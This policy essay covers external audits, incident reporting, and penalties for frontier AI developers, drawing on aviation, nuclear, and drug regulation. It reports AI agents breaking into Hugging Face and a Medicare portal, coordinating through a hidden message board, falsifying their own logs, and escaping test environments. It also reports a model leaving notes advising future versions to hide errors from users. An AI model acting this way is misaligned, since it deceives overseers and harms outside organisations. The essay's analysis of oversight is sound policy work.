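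He is right about the numbers, but a larger team wouldn't be enough by itself. The main US bank regulator had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. That year the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, and a Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the trading portfolio's results out of routine reports to the regulator. Two resident inspectors can do useful work at a nuclear plant partly because they have detailed rules to check it against and specialists to call on, and METR has much less of either.

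### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR and Redwood Research had already piloted a smaller version over three weeks in July and August, each sending one researcher to look for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the pilot's terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators couldn't disclose where it had done so. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

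The November agreements allow more openness, though the terms differ between the four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the two sides still have to agree the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring |
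| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for misaligned behaviour are | Six weeks on site; both sides intend a further eight weeks or so in early 2027, with broader access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

Apollo has four claims to test: that training didn't reward covert resistance, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't occurred when OpenAI uses its models internally, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These worries are reasonable, because OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

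OpenAI will give Apollo code, training data and intermediate versions of selected models. It can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing information affects its conclusions, so it doesn't have to endorse something it doesn't believe. Readers may still have to accept a serious finding without seeing the evidence for it.

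In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by a method its designers didn't intend. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, as the blogger thezvi points out. This restriction covers the kind of model behind OpenAI's worst known incident, in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face.

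The Apollo agreement has the most detailed published rules on talking to staff. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, and Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who wasn't selected approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learned from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

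Suppose an employee on the list tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor to finish a project on time. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitor's records or if OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

A rule against publishing unconfirmed claims has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken. The requirement to tell OpenAI about an unlisted employee is harder to defend, because employees with something awkward to report often need to speak without their employer finding out, as nuclear plant workers can with a resident inspector.

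### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics mainly complain that none of this is the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems as they arise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its criticism mostly concerns terms that the assessors and OpenAI have published.

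OpenAI said in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

thezvi sees a more basic gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that a model behaved well in training and never ask whether OpenAI should have halted work on Astra in August. He still welcomes the agreements, as the partners are credible and no one forced OpenAI to sign. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose work looks to him like a contractor's. Goodfire had reportedly turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests some independence, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own use.

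OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under September's White House Accord, according to ITPro.

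The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access two months earlier, when there were no standards either. Anthropic's agreement with METR, signed in the meantime, shows that a developer can offer far more without waiting for standards.

### The October dismissals

By the time OpenAI signed the agreements, its staff had another reason to be careful around outsiders. In early October, the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

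Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

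OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company did not give more specific reasons.

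Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, and employment privacy is a normal reason to say little. But an employee deciding whether to answer an assessor's question also doesn't know which disclosures OpenAI would treat as grounds for dismissal. The three researchers later said the November terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

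An outside authority enforces the rule against retaliation that protects nuclear workers. S.B. 53 protects safety staff at AI companies who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to responsible people within the company, but its list of recipients doesn't include private assessors such as METR.

### Audits required by law

Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors in voluntarily and can decline to renew the agreements. Illinois' S.B. 315 makes outside assessment a legal duty, which lawmakers in California and New York had dropped from their own bills. A 2025 draft of California's S.B. 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. This would have covered the question thezvi finds missing from OpenAI's programme. But developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors,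 and those with vague frameworks would have had little trouble passing.

California's legislators have also considered who should be allowed to audit. S.B. 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. This would have given companies strong reasons both to seek an audit and to look for the most lenient certifier.

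A.B. 1405, introduced the same year, dealt with the auditors' conduct. As first written, the bill would have had AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and accept complaints about misconduct. A register helps customers avoid auditors with bad records, but it doesn't test whether an auditor is competent.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues object that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's narrower agreements might both qualify. A regulator could settle this by listing the minimum access required, such as intermediate versions of the model, records from its monitors and private interviews with staff.

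### Choosing and paying the auditor

METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Donors pay most of its costs, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR therefore lacks the simplest reason a factory auditor has to please a client, which is that the client pays for the audit.

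Outside assessors still depend on the companies for access. If an assessor publishes harsh findings, the developer can choose someone else next time, leaving that assessor with little to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic select their own reviewers, so they have this power even over reviewers they don't pay.

Under the Gujarat system, developers would not choose their own auditors. A regulator could charge each large developer a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign auditors at random from an approved list. However, random assignment works best with many similar auditors, and only a few organisations have the skill to examine a frontier model. Until there are more, a regulator could choose the auditor and change it every few years, much as the NRC rotates its resident inspectors.

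### Keeping secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. Someone who has seen how one company trains its models could be very valuable to a competitor, and a description of a flaw in a model's safeguards could help attackers. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

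Assessors may need information that developers keep secret. Anthropic, for example, does not share model architecture even with METR. If a developer adopted an architecture in which a model no longer reasoned in readable text, the developer's monitors might miss dangerous plans, and outsiders would want to know.

Inspectors in older industries can see companies' secrets but face punishment for leaking them. FDA inspectors learn the details of how companies make their drugs, and a federal employee who discloses a trade secret can go to prison. Private assessors are bound mainly by contracts. A law could give accredited assessors a right of access, impose similar penalties for leaks, and let them send the regulator an unredacted report even when the public sees a shorter one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could also examine the most sensitive material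 on company premises.

### Finding enough auditors

The United States has more than 100 resident inspectors for its 94 reactors, besides the NRC's regional and headquarters staff. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo will have six at OpenAI. The same few organisations also test new models before release, review risk reports and investigate accidents.

AI can do some of an auditor's reading. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, and they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. An auditor could use such tools to decide which records to read first, but people would still need to check anything important.

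Money can attract more specialists, but the best-qualified people can also work for the developers. Some will move between inspection and development jobs, and waiting periods between those jobs reduce the already small number of people available. OpenAI's protocols already include waiting periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A government starting an AI inspectorate would probably have to pay well above normal public salaries and accept that many of its first inspectors used to work for the companies they inspect.

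### Acting on the findings

The last requirement is easy to overlook because publishing a report can seem like enough. METR and Redwood found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and the company said it had fixed them, but the assessors had no right to require a fix or return to test it. After a white finding at a nuclear plant, the NRC would return to check.

An audit law could copy parts of both older systems. The developer might have 15 working days to answer each finding in writing, as a drug maker does, and the auditor would then test the fix. More serious findings would lead to wider inspections, and the most serious would go straight to a regulator with the power to restrict the model. The law would have to set out these steps in advance, because a developer would have a strong incentive to dispute how serious a finding is if it could stop a launch.

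Developers might also show auditors less if more depended on the result. A company can be quite candid with an assessor who only gives advice. The NRC deals with this by making it an offence to give the agency false or incomplete information, and by leaving operators to fix most green findings themselves. An AI regulator could likewise let developers fix small faults themselves, so that staff have less reason to hide them.

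## Incident reports and independent investigations

Inspectors see only some of what goes wrong, so regulators in older industries also rely on reports from the people who were there. Aviation has separate systems for accidents and near misses.

### Accidents and near misses in aviation

An American airline must immediately tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) about any accident. It must also report certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls.

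The NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because investigators could not easily criticise a regulator in their own government department. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the NTSB told the FAA to change its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to a confusing set of alarms.

NTSB investigators can examine wreckage, demand records and summon witnesses. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help them, but the companies' lawyers and insurers can't take part. The NTSB then publishes the evidence, names a probable cause and recommends changes. It can't fine anyone, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Courts decide liability separately.

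Aviation has a separate system for reporting near misses because of a crash on 1 December 1974. A TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

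The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but many in aviation distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend pilots' licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within 10 days normally avoids a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. NASA removes names before it publishes anything. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

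### Reactor events and side effects of drugs

Reactor operators must notify the NRC of significant events within one, four or eight hours, depending on how serious they are, and usually send a written report within 60 days. Operators must report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the plant didn't need that system at the time. The NRC publishes most of these notices with the name of the plant.

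An incident report is of little use if nobody passes on the lesson. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers. The company had not done so by March 1979, when operators of one of its reactors at Three Mile Island made the same mistake and the core partly melted.

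Drug companies have 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected side effect. Medical device makers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

Doctors mostly report side effects voluntarily, and they miss or ignore many. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The reports can still alert the FDA to a new danger, but a low number of reports doesn't mean a drug is safe.

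AI developers could do better, because they can record what their models do and search the records. This only helps if they do search them and tell someone what they find.

### Reporting duties for AI

California's S.B. 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
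- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' S.B. 315 use the same definition (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Europe's AI Act instead covers serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets reporting deadlines for the companies that have signed it.

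| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
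| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The insurance publisher IRMI reported the New York deadlines. In both states, the initial report needs only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, but California will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

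New York's financial regulator also has broad power to write detailed rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could use that power to ask for fuller reports.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its later technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably behind the attack. It disclosed this the next day.

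California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Nobody had died or been injured, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the attack met every part of that definition. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had used every available means to finish their task. It was even harder to show that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

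The evidence of deception became much stronger on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. About 1,200 agents had found a secret message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their activity logs. California's official had answered before this evidence, the most relevant so far, was public. The question about catastrophic risk would remain, but a reporting duty is supposed to produce such evidence, so it makes little sense to require it first.

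State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 53, believes his earlier bill, S.B. 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its list of reportable incidents included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and failures of a developer's controls. But an incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument against reporting.

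OpenAI allowed the investigation by METR and Redwood and set its limits. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked at events from 26 June to 13 July. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

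At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problems. They could explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. That limit matters because OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It had noticed irregular activity as early as May, before the period the investigators could examine.

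OpenAI disclosed the missed warnings in its technical report, so it did not use the narrow terms to hide them. But readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own failures. An airline can't exclude its maintenance department from an NTSB crash investigation.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. It saw aggregate statistics and internal files that were not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

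Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents released to parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review covering billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for security tips from the public |
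| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in |

The government therefore heard nothing for 84 days, counting from 18 June in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least the last 29 of those days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

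Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning and corrected it later, as both state laws allow. The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact, and the AI Safety Institute heard about it only after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute.

If all of the rules had applied and both break-ins had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California. It went public on 21 July, before all three deadlines. For the Medicare break-in, the corresponding deadlines would have been 15, 17 and 27 August at the latest, and OpenAI would have missed the last of them by two weeks.

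One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack on it, while Services Australia didn't know it had been attacked. Voluntary disclosure is least reliable when only the company knows about the incident.

On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. Incidents that affect another organisation go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". It is reasonable to delay publication, because releasing details before the victim has fixed the flaw could help other attackers, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim privately. S.B. 53 doesn't ensure that the victim is told either, because its reports go to the state.

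### A definition that includes near misses

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change what governments know about the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or cyberattack, and security failures at a developer. They would reserve the narrower definitions in today's laws for more demanding disclosures.

The rule for medical devices suggests a simpler test, which is whether the event would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. An agent that breaks into a statistics website might break into a hospital's computers next time. Both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents would meet this test, and some of the escapes OpenAI noticed earlier might too. A report of those escapes might have led to closer monitoring before July if someone at the agency had understood it and had the power to act.

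A broad definition could also overwhelm the agency. A developer may run billions of tests, and AI models often cheat on them. A law could require developers to report promptly whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission or escapes from a closed environment, and to summarise lesser cases periodically.

Developers also need a duty to look for incidents. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before the 15 days would have begun. OpenAI now wants S.B. 53 to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

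*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes S.B. 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law did not meet that standard in its first major test.

### Protection for people who report

S.B. 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, so one who reports an agent breaking into a statistics website may not qualify. The law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Employees have more reason to want clear rules since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked with METR.

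NASA's system suggests two such rules. Employees could report to a body that can't punish them or their employer, and that body could remove their names from the reports. The law could also protect any honest report of a safety failure, even if the failure turned out not to threaten a catastrophe.

Companies have a similar worry about publicity, since a developer that publishes its incidents invites bad headlines and lawsuits, while one that looks less carefully may seem safer. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling it "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its old records, and a company that expects each discovery to be used against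 it has a reason not to do that kind of search.

Aviation's experience supports this objection for voluntary reports of near misses, which depend on trust, but the objection is much less convincing for serious events. Reactor operators file notices even though the NRC publishes them under the operators' names, because hiding an event is an offence. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to help analyse an event. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, helped to identify the important questions about the Hugging Face attack because they could discuss it in public.

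An AI law could keep near-miss reports confidential but require a public account of any incident that harms an outsider, once the victim has fixed the flaw. Prompt reporting could reduce a company's penalty for an unintentional breach, but it shouldn't excuse the company from paying for damage. Reports will be harder to anonymize than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots and only a few frontier developers. Even a summary without names might reveal which company had the incident.

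### An investigator with legal powers

Members of Congress have demanded important records about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. The attorney general can seek evidence through his lawsuit, but he is trying to prove that OpenAI broke the law, so its staff have good reason to say as little as possible. A separate investigator with the power to compel answers might get franker ones if, like the NTSB, it didn't assign blame.

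The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports what METR says a thorough investigation would need. Investigators would run the models involved to try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred. They might also remove parts of the data and retrain a model to see whether its behaviour changed. That would be expensive, so METR suggests that a narrower investigation could first give the public the basic facts.

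The law would have to make developers preserve this evidence. Airliners carry protected flight recorders, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own logs. Developers would need to keep records that their models can't alter. They would also need to keep a copy of each model involved in a serious incident, even after replacing it.

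## Penalties, shutdown orders and liability

Regulators and courts can ground an aircraft or fine its manufacturer, but the NTSB, which investigates accidents, can't do either. A company usually loses much more from a shutdown order than from a fine.

### Orders to stop in older industries

The second 737 MAX crash happened on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European authorities followed a day later, but the FAA saw no reason to. The FAA issued an emergency order on 13 March, after satellite data suggested that the two flights had behaved similarly. The order took effect immediately, and the FAA didn't have to prove first that Boeing had done anything wrong. It let the MAX fly again 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the MCAS software.

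The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In 2021 the company also agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, a little over 1% of that sum, over a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

A regulator can also limit how fast a company grows. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without four bolts. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for inspection and then barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million, which Boeing could easily afford, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. The limit let Boeing keep selling aircraft while it improved its factory, and gave it a reason to do so quickly. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many people may use a model until the developer fixes a fault.

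The Davis-Besse reactor was already shut for refuelling when workers found the corroded lid in 2002. The NRC didn't let it restart until March 2004. A year later the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever, partly because the operator had given it inaccurate information. Repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600 million, over 100 times the fine.

In medicine, a regulator may stop more than the product that caused harm. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. The FDA found that the researchers had treated him even though his test results should have excluded him, and that they had not properly reported earlier side effects. In January 2000, the agency halted every human trial at their institute. The university later paid about $517,000 to settle the government's claims.

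The regulators could act quickly because they could suspend the permission these companies and researchers needed to operate. Frontier AI developers don't need comparable permission.

### What S.B. 53 punishes

California's S.B. 53 instead penalizes large developers for breaking their own published rules. Each must publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, security, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally, among other subjects. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

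The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about whether the developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can sue for these breaches of S.B. 53. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. S.B. 53 has no equivalent of an aviation grounding order.

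A specific safety promise is more useful than a vague one, but it exposes the developer to greater legal risk because a breach is easier to prove. If a developer promises to stop a training run within 30 minutes of a serious alert unless staff show that the alert is false, the state could check the logs and prove a breach. To prove that a developer broke a promise to "take appropriate steps", the state would have to show that its steps were inappropriate, without any outside standard to measure them against.

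The list of required subjects stops a developer from publishing an almost empty framework, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for any subject. The ban on misleading statements helps somewhat, because a company with a vague framework could still violate it by telling the public that its monitoring was much better than it was.

Proving either kind of breach requires people who can read a developer's technical records. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for such work.

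### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models or appoint experts to test them, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer can't escape these powers by writing a weak framework. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for negligent or deliberate breaches, including refusing to give the Commission documents or access to a model.

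The Commission appears not to have fined any AI developer under these powers by mid-November 2026, three and a half months after they took effect. That isn't surprising, because it must first send the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The company can also challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later.

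### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The US Commerce Department acted much faster, without any law written for AI. In June 2026 it barred Anthropic from offering Mythos to foreigners, and it lifted the ban after 18 days.

The legal basis was export control, which the department normally uses to stop products such as advanced chips and weapons parts from reaching other countries. Under a 2018 law, it can require a licence to export technology that it considers a threat to national security. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts is debatable, since the user gets answers rather than a copy of the model. But a company that ignored the department would take a large risk, because wilful violations can lead to 20 years in prison and courts have limited power to review the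 department's decisions.

This was the closest frontier AI has come to the grounding of an airliner. The FAA, however, published the changes it required for the MAX to fly again and invited comments on them. AI companies had no clear criteria to meet, as Dean Ball complained.

Export controls can keep a model from foreign users, but they aren't designed to stop an American company from running unsafe tests in its own data centre.

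### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has begun to examine what AI companies tell the public about safety. An official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC has since sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for records on security failures, privacy, safeguards and marketing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*, which relays Axios reporting. It has also demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic and other companies.

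A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived consumers, even if no law required it to make the promise. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can put the company under a binding order and seek fines if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

Such an order could make a developer's safety promises enforceable nationwide. But the FTC would have to show that the promises were misleading in a way that mattered to consumers, which may be hard when the promises are in a technical document that few customers read.

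### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and much of his case also concerns the gap between what the company promised and what it did. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while deliberately removing safeguards from them. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

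OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the larger number comes from OpenAI's own reports and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor, but the state can't easily tell. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

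OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He pointed to its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to work with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

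The complaint's first page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law as legal grounds, but not S.B. 53. That omission is striking, since the state accuses a frontier developer of breaking its own rules. The state could still rely on S.B. 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, including breaches of other laws.

One possible reason is that S.B. 53 covers only the published framework and catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about safety in general, and under it the state doesn't have to connect an attack that injured nobody to a possible catastrophe. That law also lets a judge order a company to change its conduct.

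To prove nuisance, the state has to show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably interferes with a right that the public shares. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

Courts have disagreed about what nuisance law covers. Ten Californian cities and counties won a case against makers of lead paint, which ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law didn't apply to the sale of a lawful product. California's claim against OpenAI may be easier in one respect, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and the state doesn't have to blame it for what customers did with a product.

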